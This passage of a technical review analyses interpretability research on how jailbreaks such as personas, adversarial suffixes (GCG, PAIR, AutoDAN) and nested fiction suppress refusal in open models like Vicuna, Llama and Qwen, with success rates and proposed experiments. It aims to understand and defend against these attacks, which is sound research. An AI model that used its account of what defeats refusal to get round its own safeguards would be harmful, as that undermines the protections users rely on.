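There is less evidence from the Llama models. So few attacks worked on them that Ball and colleagues could build only two or three vectors per model and test them on 37 to 50 prompts. One of those attacks combines a hypothetical scenario, rules against refusing and an adversarial suffix, so it doesn't belong clearly to one family.

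### Harm suppression

Ball and colleagues suspected that the jailbreak vectors work across types because they all weaken the model's harm signal. They computed a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In all of the four susceptible models except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed clearly against this direction. Successful jailbreak prompts also had a smaller component along it than plain harmful requests.

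However, the types that weakened the harm signal most were not the most successful. Hiding a request among poetry-writing tasks was among those that weakened it most, but it worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, a malicious persona weakened the signal much less yet worked on 96% of requests.

This mismatch is weaker evidence against harm suppression than it looks, because the harm readings come only from successful prompts. If a jailbreak type worked only when it pushed the harm signal very low, and it rarely did, it would have a low success rate but its successful prompts would show a large drop. Comparing successful and failed prompts of the same type avoids this problem. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for roleplay and found about the same harm signal in both.

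Ball and colleagues also removed the harmfulness direction from every jailbreak vector and repeated the steering. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked:

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
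| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 18.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

(The paper's summary gives 35.4% for Llama 3 8B as well, which looks like a copying error. The 18.8% here is the average of its detailed results.)

With the harm direction removed, the jailbreak vectors did only somewhat better than a random vector in the Vicuna models and Llama 2. In MPT they worked almost as well as before, so what they share there lies mostly outside this direction. Ball and colleagues conclude that harm suppression is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one.

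Removing the harm direction barely lowered the cosine similarities between the vectors. So in most of the models, the vectors' similarity comes mainly from something other than what makes them restore refusals.

"Harm suppression" may also be too specific a name. Ball and colleagues took the direction from activations at the end of the instruction, which, as they acknowledge, are closely tied to the decision to refuse. Some of the lost harm recognition they measured could therefore be lost refusal. When they repeated the harm measurements with a direction averaged over all the request's tokens, they saw a similar pattern, though the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT.

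In the first preprint of this work, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) studied 24 jailbreak types in only one model, Vicuna 13B. (Rimsky and Panickssery are the same person.) They suggested in the abstract that effective jailbreaks may work through similar mechanisms, but in the introduction they argued from the uneven harm suppression that "there are different mechanisms at play". The 2026 version still reports uneven suppression but presents the shared component as the main finding.

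### What the vectors have in common by construction

A jailbreak vector runs from the average plain request to the average jailbreak prompt. All the vectors for a model therefore start at nearly the same point, and this alone can make them similar. Suppose the average activations for jailbreak A, jailbreak B and plain requests are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two jailbreaks have nothing in common here, but their vectors are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and

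$$\cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{0 + 0 + 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

Ball and colleagues found similar average cosines, from 0.49 to 0.66. Real activations will be less regular than this, but those averages are not strong evidence of a shared mechanism without a control that has the same starting point.

They did include one such control, a vector for translating requests into Italian, which rarely jailbreaks these models. Its cosine similarities with the other vectors were clearly lower, though the gap was smaller in MPT. But a plain request translated into Italian still lacks the extra instructions that most jailbreaks add, so its vector may not point away from whatever plain requests have in common.

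The Italian vector also raises a problem for the steering results. The Italian jailbreak hardly ever works, yet in the 2024 preprint, subtracting its vector left only about 38% of successful jailbreaks working, compared with 79% for a random vector. The preprint attributes this to noise, but the random vector should have added noise too. More likely, subtracting any vector measured from plain harmful requests pushes activations back toward those requests, which the model refuses. This can't explain the whole effect, because the vectors from effective jailbreaks stopped many more jailbreaks than the Italian one did.

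The data already include better controls. Three of the 26 jailbreak types are near copies of effective ones, with the crucial instruction reversed or made harmless. One invites the model to apologise where the original forbids it. These three worked on only 5 to 8% of requests in Vicuna 13B. They have the same starting point as the effective versions and nearly the same format, so subtracting their vectors would show how much of the transfer depends on what makes a jailbreak succeed.

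The strength of the steering matters too. Qwen had the most complete transfer, but subtracting the vectors also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points, compared with 5 or less in the other models. According to the preprint, Vicuna still answered harmless questions under its version of the steering, so the vectors don't simply make a model refuse everything.

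A test at different depths in Qwen may indicate where the jailbreaks become alike. Vectors from two middle layers left between 0.4% and 28% of jailbreaks working. At layer 4, every vector left at least 62% working, not much better than the 77% left by a random vector. Different jailbreaks may still be distinct at layer 4 and converge by the middle of the model, or steering at layer 4 may do little to any jailbreak. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations because each pools 12 jailbreak types. If a layer-4 vector stopped only its own type, the average would still be about 70%.

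### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch and colleagues asked whether successful jailbreaks look the same inside a model from one attack to another. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests, which makes 10,500 prompts. Including the 300 original requests gives the total of 10,800 they report. The five models were Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral's Ministral 8B.

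The probes read the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, and predicted whether the model would give a harmful answer. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns. When every attack appeared in the training data, accuracy was above 80% for the Llama and Mistral models and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen. Half of the prompts were successful attacks, so guessing would score 50%.

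Kirch and colleagues trained probes on the ten most successful attacks for each model, leaving out one attack at a time. On the omitted attack, the probes' average accuracy was typically under 70% and often fell below chance. Non-linear probes also generalized poorly. Only the Mistral model's probes transferred consistently. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

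They sensibly caution that universal features might exist in a form these probes can't detect. A probe may also score well just by detecting which attack a prompt uses and applying that attack's success rate from the training data.

Suppose attack A works on 80 of 100 requests and attack B on 20 of 100, so that half of the 200 prompts are successes, as in the balanced data. A probe that only detects which attack was used will label every A prompt a success and every B prompt a failure, and it will be right 80% of the time. If attack C looks like A but works on only 30 of 100 requests, the probe will label every C prompt a success and be right 30% of the time. The probe has no information about why any jailbreak works, yet its results resemble the published ones, with good accuracy on known attacks and worse than chance on a new one.

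Accuracy can also fall because the threshold is wrong. If attack C shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount, a probe might rank the attack's successes above its failures but still classify them all the same way. Researchers could detect this by calculating AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, separately for each held-out attack.

The probes had a potential advantage in this test. All 300 requests appear under every attack, so the probes had probably been trained on most of the test requests in another form. If some requests were easy to jailbreak whatever the method, the probes could have used that, but it evidently didn't help much.

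Some models had few successful jailbreaks. The best attack on Llama 3.2 worked on 14% of requests, or 42 prompts, so the ten best attacks together produced at most 420 successes. One attack on Mistral produced more than 270. A larger and more varied set of successes might help explain why Mistral's probes transferred better, but it can't be the full explanation, because Qwen's best attack worked on more than 60% of requests and its probes didn't transfer well.

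Kirch and colleagues say that this Mistral model had no explicit safety training. If so, some of the failed jailbreaks may have little to do with refusal. A model willing to answer can still fail because it can't decode a scrambled request, and the automatic judge would count that as a failed jailbreak. A probe that detects whether the model understood the request might then work across many attacks.

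### Steering with the probes

To check whether the model uses what the probes had found, Kirch and colleagues changed its activations until the probe predicted the opposite outcome. They did this on 100 plain harmful requests and kept only changes that left MMLU scores about the same. With the non-linear probes, pushing the activations toward predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Pushing them toward predicted failure reduced the rate at least as much as a short round of safety fine-tuning did.

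This is causal evidence that the features affect whether a model complies. Because none of the 100 requests contained a jailbreak, the result isn't evidence that jailbreak families differ. If anything, it is consistent with a shared mechanism, since a probe trained on many attacks at once could change the answers even to these requests.

Kirch and colleagues also argue that the features must be non-linear, because steering with the non-linear probes worked better. But the two methods also differ in how they change activations. The linear method adds the same vector to every token's activation, while the non-linear one adjusts each activation in repeated steps until it reaches a target. Using the linear probe with the same stepwise procedure would show how much of the advantage comes from non-linearity.

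### A common pattern in refusal and agreement heads

In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026, originally *JailbreakLens*), He, Wang and colleagues looked for a common pattern in the model's components. They studied seven attacks on five models, all from the Llama lineage: Llama 2 and Vicuna (a fine-tuned Llama) in two sizes each, and Llama 3 8B.

For each attention head and MLP, they calculated how much its output directly favours a refusal word over an agreement word:

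$$s_c(x) = F_c(x)^{\top} W_{refuse} - F_c(x)^{\top} W_{agree}$$

$F_c(x)$ is the component's output on prompt $x$, and the two $W$ vectors are the weights the model uses to score each word. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 favoured refusal far more than the others, and one in layer 26 favoured agreement. Vicuna 7B's most important heads are in the same places.

He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head. Their own figures don't bear this out. In the table, 1 is the refusal head's normal level on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level on harmless ones:

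| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, refusal head | Llama 2 7B, agreement head | Vicuna 7B, refusal head | Vicuna 7B, agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR (rewritten by a model) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and nested in a task) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
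| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (hidden in code) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompt) | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated template) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

In Llama 2 7B, GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head fully active and strengthen only the agreement head. GPTFuzz weakens the refusal head and hardly affects the agreement head. DeepInception weakens the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head. The same attack can act differently in another model, as ReNeLLM does in Vicuna. Across all five models, the refusal head stays above 0.85 in 13 of the 35 combinations of attack and model. He and colleagues count activation above that level as strong.

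Components other than these heads may also promote or oppose refusal, but the data for individual heads look more varied than the paper's conclusion implies.

He and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful from safe requests and applied them to the jailbreak prompts. In the first ten or so layers, the probes labelled most jailbreaks safe. They interpret this as a shared deception, but the probes were still becoming accurate in those layers. In later layers, the labels differed between attacks. In Llama 2 7B, the probes still labelled the three nested or encoded attacks safe, but by the final layers they labelled PAIR and AutoDAN prompts harmful.

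A prompt's probability of being labelled safe correlated with changes in the key components, at 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. This correlation is consistent, but it doesn't show a shared cause. The two measures are also partly dependent, since the refusal and agreement words come from the direction that the probe found. The component scores count only direct effects on the output, so they favour late layers. Two attacks could therefore act through different early components and still look the same at the output.

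Some attacks got an answer immediately, while others got a refusal first and then an answer. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active at the start of the response and faded later. The prompt's instructions may partly explain this, because the AutoDAN prompt in Kirch and colleagues' collection asks for an ordinary reply followed by an unrestricted one. A refusal followed by an answer could also help explain why *HARC* found an active refusal signal on successful PAIR prompts.

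### How transfer can succeed while probes fail

Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues both tested Llama 3.2 3B. In that model, the jailbreak vectors transferred fairly well but the probes generally did not, so a difference in models can't explain why the steering and probe results disagree.

A toy model with invented numbers reproduces both results. It refuses when its harm signal minus its push to comply exceeds 2. One attack rewords the request, which lowers the harm signal. The other adds a persona, which raises the push to comply without changing the harm signal.

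| Prompt | Harm signal | Push to comply | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Rewording that fails | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| Rewording that works | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answers |
| Persona that fails | 5 | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| Persona that works | 5 | 4 | 1 | Answers |

Computed from only the successful prompts, the jailbreak vectors are (−4, 0) for rewording and (0, 4) for the persona. These vectors are perpendicular and the attacks have different causes, but subtracting either vector stops the other attack. Subtracting the rewording vector from the successful persona prompt gives (9, 4), a difference of 5, so the model refuses. Subtracting the persona vector from the successful rewording prompt gives (1, −4), also a difference of 5, so the model refuses again.

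The probe trained on the persona prompts learns to predict success from a strong push to comply, so it labels both rewording prompts as failures. The probe trained on the rewording prompts learns to predict success from a low harm signal, so it labels both persona prompts as failures. Each probe is right about only one of the two prompts it wasn't trained on.

Transfer succeeds here because both signals feed into the same decision, as the weapons and privacy routes did in the earlier bottleneck example. A vector that restores refusal can therefore compensate for an attack without reversing what the attack did. Ball and colleagues' transfer results show that the same correction works against many jailbreaks, which is useful for defence but doesn't show that the jailbreaks share a mechanism.

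The toy model fits Kirch and colleagues' conclusion better, but doesn't settle it. They trained probes on nine attacks at once. With such varied data, a probe should learn the difference between the two signals if it is easy to read, because that difference predicts success for every attack. Their failure to find a general predictor suggests that the difference isn't easy to read at the last prompt token, that averaging over layers blurred it, or that the probes learned to identify the attack instead because that was easier.

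### An experiment to separate the explanations

In the toy model, a researcher can find the cause of each jailbreak by resetting a signal to its normal value instead of adding a fixed amount. Setting the harm signal to 5, its level on the plain request, makes the model refuse the successful rewording. The persona prompt's harm signal is already 5, so this reset has no effect and the model still answers. Resetting the push to comply to 0 makes the model refuse the persona prompt, but it still answers the rewording.

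To run the same test in a real model, researchers would take each successful jailbreak and replace one signal or group of components at a time with its value from a run on the plain request. They would choose the replacements using one family and apply them to all the others, layer by layer. If the families share a mechanism from the start, replacements chosen using one family should stop the others even in early layers. If the families converge only in later layers, early replacements should stop mainly the family used to choose them, while late ones should stop them all. Chowdhury and colleagues ran tests of this general kind on the parts of one roleplay wrapper and found that the scenario and the suffix depended on different components.

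The training data for probes should also contain equal numbers of successes and failures for each attack, so that a probe can't predict success just by identifying the attack. If probes trained this way still couldn't predict success on an unfamiliar attack, the case for distinct mechanisms would be much stronger.

Repeating these experiments on newer models would make the results more relevant, but it would be harder. All the models in these three studies date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, and many of the attacks are just as old. One amoral persona in Ball and colleagues' collection worked on 97% of requests in Vicuna 13B and on less than 3% in each of the Llama models. A study of current models would need attacks that still succeed often enough to compare, and those may work differently from the ones that safety training has since blocked.

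## Grouping prompts by their internal traces

Almost every comparison so far has started with groups that researchers chose in advance, such as health requests and crime requests, or persona jailbreaks and suffix jailbreaks. If these groups don't match differences in how the model processes prompts, each one may mix several mechanisms. In mechanistic clustering, researchers first trace how the model processes each prompt, then group prompts with similar traces, and only then look at what the prompts in each group have in common.

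Grouping prompts by their internal traces has worked fairly well on simple language tasks. There is much less evidence about refusal and jailbreaks, partly because several seemingly relevant studies cluster neurons or features instead of prompts.

### How averaging hides mechanisms

The usual way to find a circuit is to compute an attribution score $s(e; x_i)$ for each connection $e$ on each prompt $x_i$, and then average over all $n$ prompts:

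$$\bar s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

The connections with the highest averages form the circuit. This makes sense if the model handles all the prompts in the same way, but the procedure doesn't check whether it does.

Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts in three different ways, with these invented scores:

| Connection | 50 prompts of type X | 45 prompts of type Y | 5 prompts of type Z | Average |
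|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

A researcher who keeps the three highest averages gets connections 1, 2 and 4. This circuit reproduces the refusals of types X and Y, so its average faithfulness could be about 0.95, even though no prompt uses both connections 1 and 2. It leaves out connection 3, which every type Z refusal depends on. A connection that promotes refusal on some prompts and opposes it on others could also drop out, because its positive and negative scores would cancel.

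Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this kind of blending on purpose by mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, where the prompt lists some objects and the boxes they are in, and the model has to say what one of the boxes contains. They found three circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each made of the top 5% of connections:

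| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task. (A negative score means the circuit does worse than having no connections active.) The mixed circuit does well on both, so a researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model adds numbers and looks up boxes by the same mechanism.

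The mixed circuit is mostly the other two combined. It shares 55% of its connections with only the entity-binding circuit, 15% with only the addition circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. Rai and colleagues got similar results with other pairs of tasks, and in GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B.

These are simple tasks with one correct next word, and they don't involve refusal. But the problem is general, so high faithfulness on a varied set of refusals doesn't show that the refusals share a mechanism.

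Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled their prompts, as is usual, to find the circuit that makes Llama 2 7B begin an agreeable answer when an adversarial suffix follows a harmful request. They used 100 prompts from each of two sets, one covering only hacking and theft and the other a range of harms. Each circuit had 5% of the model's 1,592,881 connections, or about 80,000.

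They then ablated the circuit while the model chose the first token of its answer, and let the intact model write the rest. With the best version of the method, the model refused 48% of the hacking prompts and 80% of the varied ones. When the answer started with a random token instead, it refused 28% and 30%. The circuits therefore affect whether the model starts to comply. However, the ablated model tended to open every answer with the same repeated tokens, which may account for some of the refusals. The 80,000 connections could also easily contain several mechanisms, and the experiment can't show whether all the suffixes work through the same ones.

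Pooling can also blur the role of a single feature. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a weighted sum of 75 SAE features to predict how strongly Llama 3.2 3B leans toward refusing. One feature was active both on requests for conspiracy stories and on harmless requests to extract subject lines from business emails. The weighted sum gives a feature the same weight on every prompt, and Habibi and colleagues think the harmless cases explain why this feature counted toward compliance even on harmful requests. On harmful prompts that the model refused half the time, the weighted sum predicted the outcome correctly for 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate weights for different groups of prompts might improve the predictions, but the chosen features may also leave out much of what determines refusal.

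### Several circuits within one task

A model can use different mechanisms for prompts from the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. The tasks were addition, entity binding, completing a repeated sequence and indirect object identification (IOI). An IOI prompt mentions two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the model has to name the recipient.

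They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on held-out prompts from other variants of the same task. A circuit failed only if it performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

The one-way results are ambiguous. The circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs, or the two circuits may overlap only in part. Even some of the seven two-way failures were narrow. In one, a circuit fell short by 5.9 points, with a noise margin of 5.3.

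One of the largest gaps came from changing which box the question asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scored 0.93. The circuits changed gradually with position, though. Those for neighbouring boxes had Jaccard overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last. A clustering algorithm will still divide such prompts into groups, but the boundaries in the middle won't mean much. Refusals might vary gradually too, for instance from plainly harmful requests to borderline ones.

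Circuit overlap poorly predicted whether circuits could replace each other. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so 0.54 is close to the highest overlap one could expect.

Kasliwal and colleagues found an overlap of 0.571 between the channels behind refusals of different harms, and a similar baseline would help interpret it. They used another method on another kind of component, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if their method also gave an overlap of about 0.6 between two halves of the crime prompts, 0.571 would suggest that the categories differ very little.

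### From traces to clusters

To separate mechanisms before averaging, Rai and colleagues add a grouping step to the usual procedure. The version they tested works like this:

1. Compute attribution scores for every prompt separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives each prompt a list of about a million scores.
2. Simplify each list. Keep the strongest connections that together account for 99% of the prompt's total attribution, mark them 1, and mark all the others 0. Then compress the list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis.
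3. Cluster the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that sorts them into a chosen number of groups so that each prompt is close to its group's average.
4. Find one circuit for each group by the ordinary method.
5. Test every circuit on held-out prompts.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random groups of the same sizes.

The last step matters because any division of the data will produce somewhat different circuits. The clusters are informative only if their circuits differ in a way that circuits from random groups don't.

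When the prompts came from several tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from just one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. GPT-2's prompts formed seven clusters, four for IOI and three for sequence completion. The IOI circuits scored near zero on sequence completion, and the sequence circuits scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, whereas circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both tasks.

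This test is easy because the tasks look nothing alike, and counting the words in each prompt would probably separate them too. Attribution also requires a counterfactual version of each prompt, and each task had its own rule for making one, so some of the separation could come from those rules.

The results within a single task are weaker but more relevant to refusal. In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, and the clusters mostly separated the two variants. Circuits from the clusters showed a clear split between the variants in four of these pairs and a weaker split in one more, while circuits from random groups showed a split in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the clusters had no consistent advantage over random groups.

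Even these results relied partly on knowing the number of variants in advance. Rai and colleagues chose the number of clusters for the mixed tasks with the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in unstructured data. On sets with only two or three variants, this rule typically chose about ten clusters, so they set the number to match the variants they had written. Nobody knows the right number for refusals, and the researchers acknowledge that their results show what the method can recover when the number is right.

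A clean split between clusters can also be misleading. In Llama, the clustering perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words. Yet on the word problems, the circuit for symbols scored 1.00 and the circuit for words scored 0.97. On the sums in symbols, the circuit for words scored 0.90 and the circuit for symbols scored 0.93. The two circuits are nearly interchangeable, even though they share only about half of their connections. The clusters may reflect differences in how the model reads the two formats, while it adds in much the same way for both. Similarly, weapons requests and privacy requests could form two separate clusters because their words differ, even if the model refuses both through the same mechanism.

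### The same components with different signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each prompt without using a counterfactual version of the prompt. They begin with the components that directly favour the correct answer. To find out why each attention head in the trace attends to a particular token, they split the outputs of earlier components into parts that could influence that attention. They remove the most influential parts one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed parts are the signals the head depended on. The researchers then repeat the process for the attention heads that sent those signals.

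On IOI prompts, the traces formed well-defined clusters that differed between models. In GPT-2 the clusters depended heavily on the order of the two names, while in Pythia 160M, another small model, they followed finer changes in wording.

Rai and colleagues' clusters also split GPT-2's IOI prompts roughly by name order, which is reassuring because the two methods build their traces so differently. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, prompts with different name orders shared a cluster. Any clusters of refusals may therefore apply only to the model they came from, much as the same jailbreak family can affect different signals in different models.

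The traces also capture the signals between components, which a list of components would miss. Attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues ran the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same components in each language, but the signals between them were often specific to the language. Two refusals could likewise involve the same heads, even if one of those heads passed on information about weapons in one case and about someone's private details in the other. Clustering by signals might separate these refusals, even though clustering by heads would put them together.

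The method could be difficult to adapt to refusal. It traces backwards from one attention decision to the next, so it can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but apparently doesn't explain what made the MLP produce it. This gap matters for refusal because Weng and colleagues found that much of the conversion from a harm signal to refusal words happens in late MLPs.

### Jailbreak types in activation space

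Ball and colleagues began their study of jailbreak vectors with a simpler kind of grouping. For the four models that are easy to jailbreak, they reduced the differences between jailbreak prompts and plain requests with principal component analysis and plotted each one before averaging the differences into vectors.

Prompts with the same type of jailbreak clearly grouped together. This is unsurprising for most types, because all prompts of a type share a template and the subtraction leaves the template's effect in place. The grouping of the GCG prompts is more interesting because each had its own suffix. However, they all end in gibberish, and the model may represent this whether or not the attack works.

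In the two Vicuna models, some related types of jailbreak also lay close together. Rules about the style of the answer formed one group, malicious personas another, and fiction and distracting tasks a third. The pattern was weaker in Qwen1.5 and MPT. Ball and colleagues point out that a person sorting the jailbreaks by meaning would group them in roughly the same way. They warn that jailbreaks with similar meanings may work through different processes, and that jailbreaks with different meanings may work through the same one. The transfer they later found between jailbreak vectors is compatible with the second possibility.

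The plots also appear to include failed attempts. For example, the poetry-writing jailbreak usually failed in Vicuna 13B, so most of that group would be failures. The prompts in such a group share the effect of the jailbreak's text on the activations, but that effect may not be what makes a jailbreak succeed. Marking successes and failures separately within each type would show whether they lie in different places.

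### 150 versions of one prompt

A better starting point is a set of prompts that differ only slightly but get very different results. In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, Neil Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt in which a hurried user asks about medication and Llama 3.1 8B gives dangerous advice 5.5% of the time. (This is not the Chowdhury of the roleplay study.) When they reworded parts of the prompt to make 150 variants with similar meanings, the rate of dangerous advice ranged from 0 to 88.5%. The topic can't explain that range because it is the same in every variant.

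The case shows how much a model's safety can depend on small changes in wording. It isn't a typical jailbreak, because the user doesn't ask for anything harmful and the safe reply is careful advice, not a refusal.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which MLP neurons influenced the start of the answer for each variant. They recorded how much each word of the prompt contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the most likely next tokens. They grouped neurons that were similar in both respects into 20 clusters, and language models then described each cluster.

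Rai and colleagues' method groups prompts, while ADAG groups neurons. ADAG's groups show which neurons do similar work across the variants, but not whether the successful variants succeed for the same reason.

To test the clusters, Arora and colleagues steered them on the original prompt, either setting a cluster's neurons to zero or doubling their activations. They generated 50 answers each time. Without steering, 28% of the answers gave harmful advice. (This is higher than the original 5.5%, and they used a different judge.)

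| Cluster, by its automatic label | Neurons | Correlation with success across variants | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects to pill safety | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Responds to the user's complaint | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Deflects to medication safety | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Frames unsafe pill advice | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

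The top two clusters are small groups of neurons, and both behave as expected. Variants that rely more on the pill-safety neurons succeed less often, and zeroing those neurons raises the rate of harmful advice from 28% to about 90%. The complaint neurons have the opposite effect.

The other three clusters are harder to interpret. Variants that rely more on the "deflects to medication safety" cluster succeed less often, but zeroing that cluster on the original prompt stopped harmful advice completely. The 51-neuron cluster shows the same mismatch, and Arora and colleagues suggest that it is responsible for following instructions in general. The last cluster has a weak positive correlation with success, yet zeroing it made harmful advice more common. So neither a cluster's label nor its correlation with the outcome reliably predicts the effect of intervening on it.

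Zeroing the pill-safety neurons also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Since 88% of the steered answers were harmful, at least 9% must have been both harmful and incoherent.

Arora and colleagues steered the model only on the original prompt. Some variants may succeed because they weaken the pill-safety neurons and others because they activate the complaint neurons, or every successful variant may do both. Clustering the 150 variants by their traces and repeating the steering on each cluster would help show which is the case.

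### Other traces of individual prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) graphed the active features and connections in Llama 2 7B for each prompt. They compared the graph for each attack with the graph for a harmless prompt to find features that weakened, features that appeared, and paths that changed in strength. In the main experiment, only 4 of 30 attacks succeeded. Changes in the strongest paths correlated with success at 0.46, and the other three measures did not correlate significantly with it.

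Even that correlation is difficult to interpret, because the two prompts in a pair can be about unrelated things. One pair matches a question about photosynthesis with an instruction to ignore safety training. The graphs for such a pair differ because of topic, wording and length, as well as any effect of the attack. Comparing each attack with a plain version of the same harmful request would remove much of the unrelated variation.

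Wagle and colleagues also ablated the top three features in each of the four successful attacks, and all four attacks still worked. They take this as a sign that the attacks depend on distributed pathways, which is possible, but they may instead have ablated the wrong features. They say in the abstract that targeted interventions improved the model's robustness, but this experiment doesn't support that claim.

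*From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (Das, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) clusters the SAE features within a harmful prompt rather than the prompts themselves. The closest thing to a set of traces for individual refusals may be the feature sets that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* found by ablation, one harmful prompt at a time. Researchers could compare those sets and group the prompts that share them. They would first need to run the search more than once on each prompt, because a prompt may have several different sets that work equally well.

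None of these studies clusters refused or jailbroken prompts by their individual circuits. Such a study may well exist, since this kind of work is recent and goes by many names.

### What a refusal study would need to check

A natural trace for refusal would score each connection by how much it raises the model's preference for refusal words over compliance words at the start of the answer. In some jailbreaks that He and colleagues found, the model refused first and answered afterwards. Tracing the first token would group these with ordinary refusals, so a study would have to trace them at a later token or exclude them.

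Topic and template are the most obvious possible causes of false clusters. Researchers can control for them by placing the same requests in every template and giving each harmful request a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording. The counterparts should follow one rule for all kinds of request, so that the rule can't create clusters. Length could also create false clusters, because a long roleplay prompt may spread its attribution over more connections than a one-line request. Comparing prompts of similar length, or adding neutral text to the short ones, would show how much length affects the clusters.

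Clustering the same prompts by their text alone would also be a useful check. Wang and colleagues found simple word counts could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as activations did. If word counts also produce the same clusters of refusals, the internal traces may have added nothing. The interesting prompts would be those the two methods sort differently, such as a weapons request whose trace resembles those of privacy requests.

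The clusters should also be stable. On one mixture of tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, four versions of Rai and colleagues' clustering produced 7, 8, 12 and 13 groups. Researchers studying refusal could repeat the clustering on random halves of the prompts, with different random starting points and a different attribution method, and count how often the same two prompts end up together. If the traces consist of SAE features, they should also use a second SAE, since two SAEs trained on the same data can have mostly different features. Pairs of prompts that stay together across these runs are better evidence than any single set of clusters. If prompts keep moving between groups, the variation may be gradual.

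Researchers would next assign held-out prompts to clusters by their traces alone, then test every circuit on every group. Choosing the best circuit for each prompt afterwards would inflate the results, because even random groups offer several circuits to choose from. Each circuit should first reproduce the behaviour of its own group. With one of the faster attribution methods, 17 of 59 circuits in Rai and colleagues' study scored below 0.3 on the variant they came from, so their failure on other variants is not evidence that those variants use different mechanisms.

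The faithfulness score can become very large or negative when the full model hardly differs from the model with no active connections. In Rai and colleagues' tables, 125 of 817 scores lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and one reaches 2.49. A prompt that the model only just refuses could produce an extreme score simply because the difference between the two models is small, so a study should also report the unscaled change in refusal.

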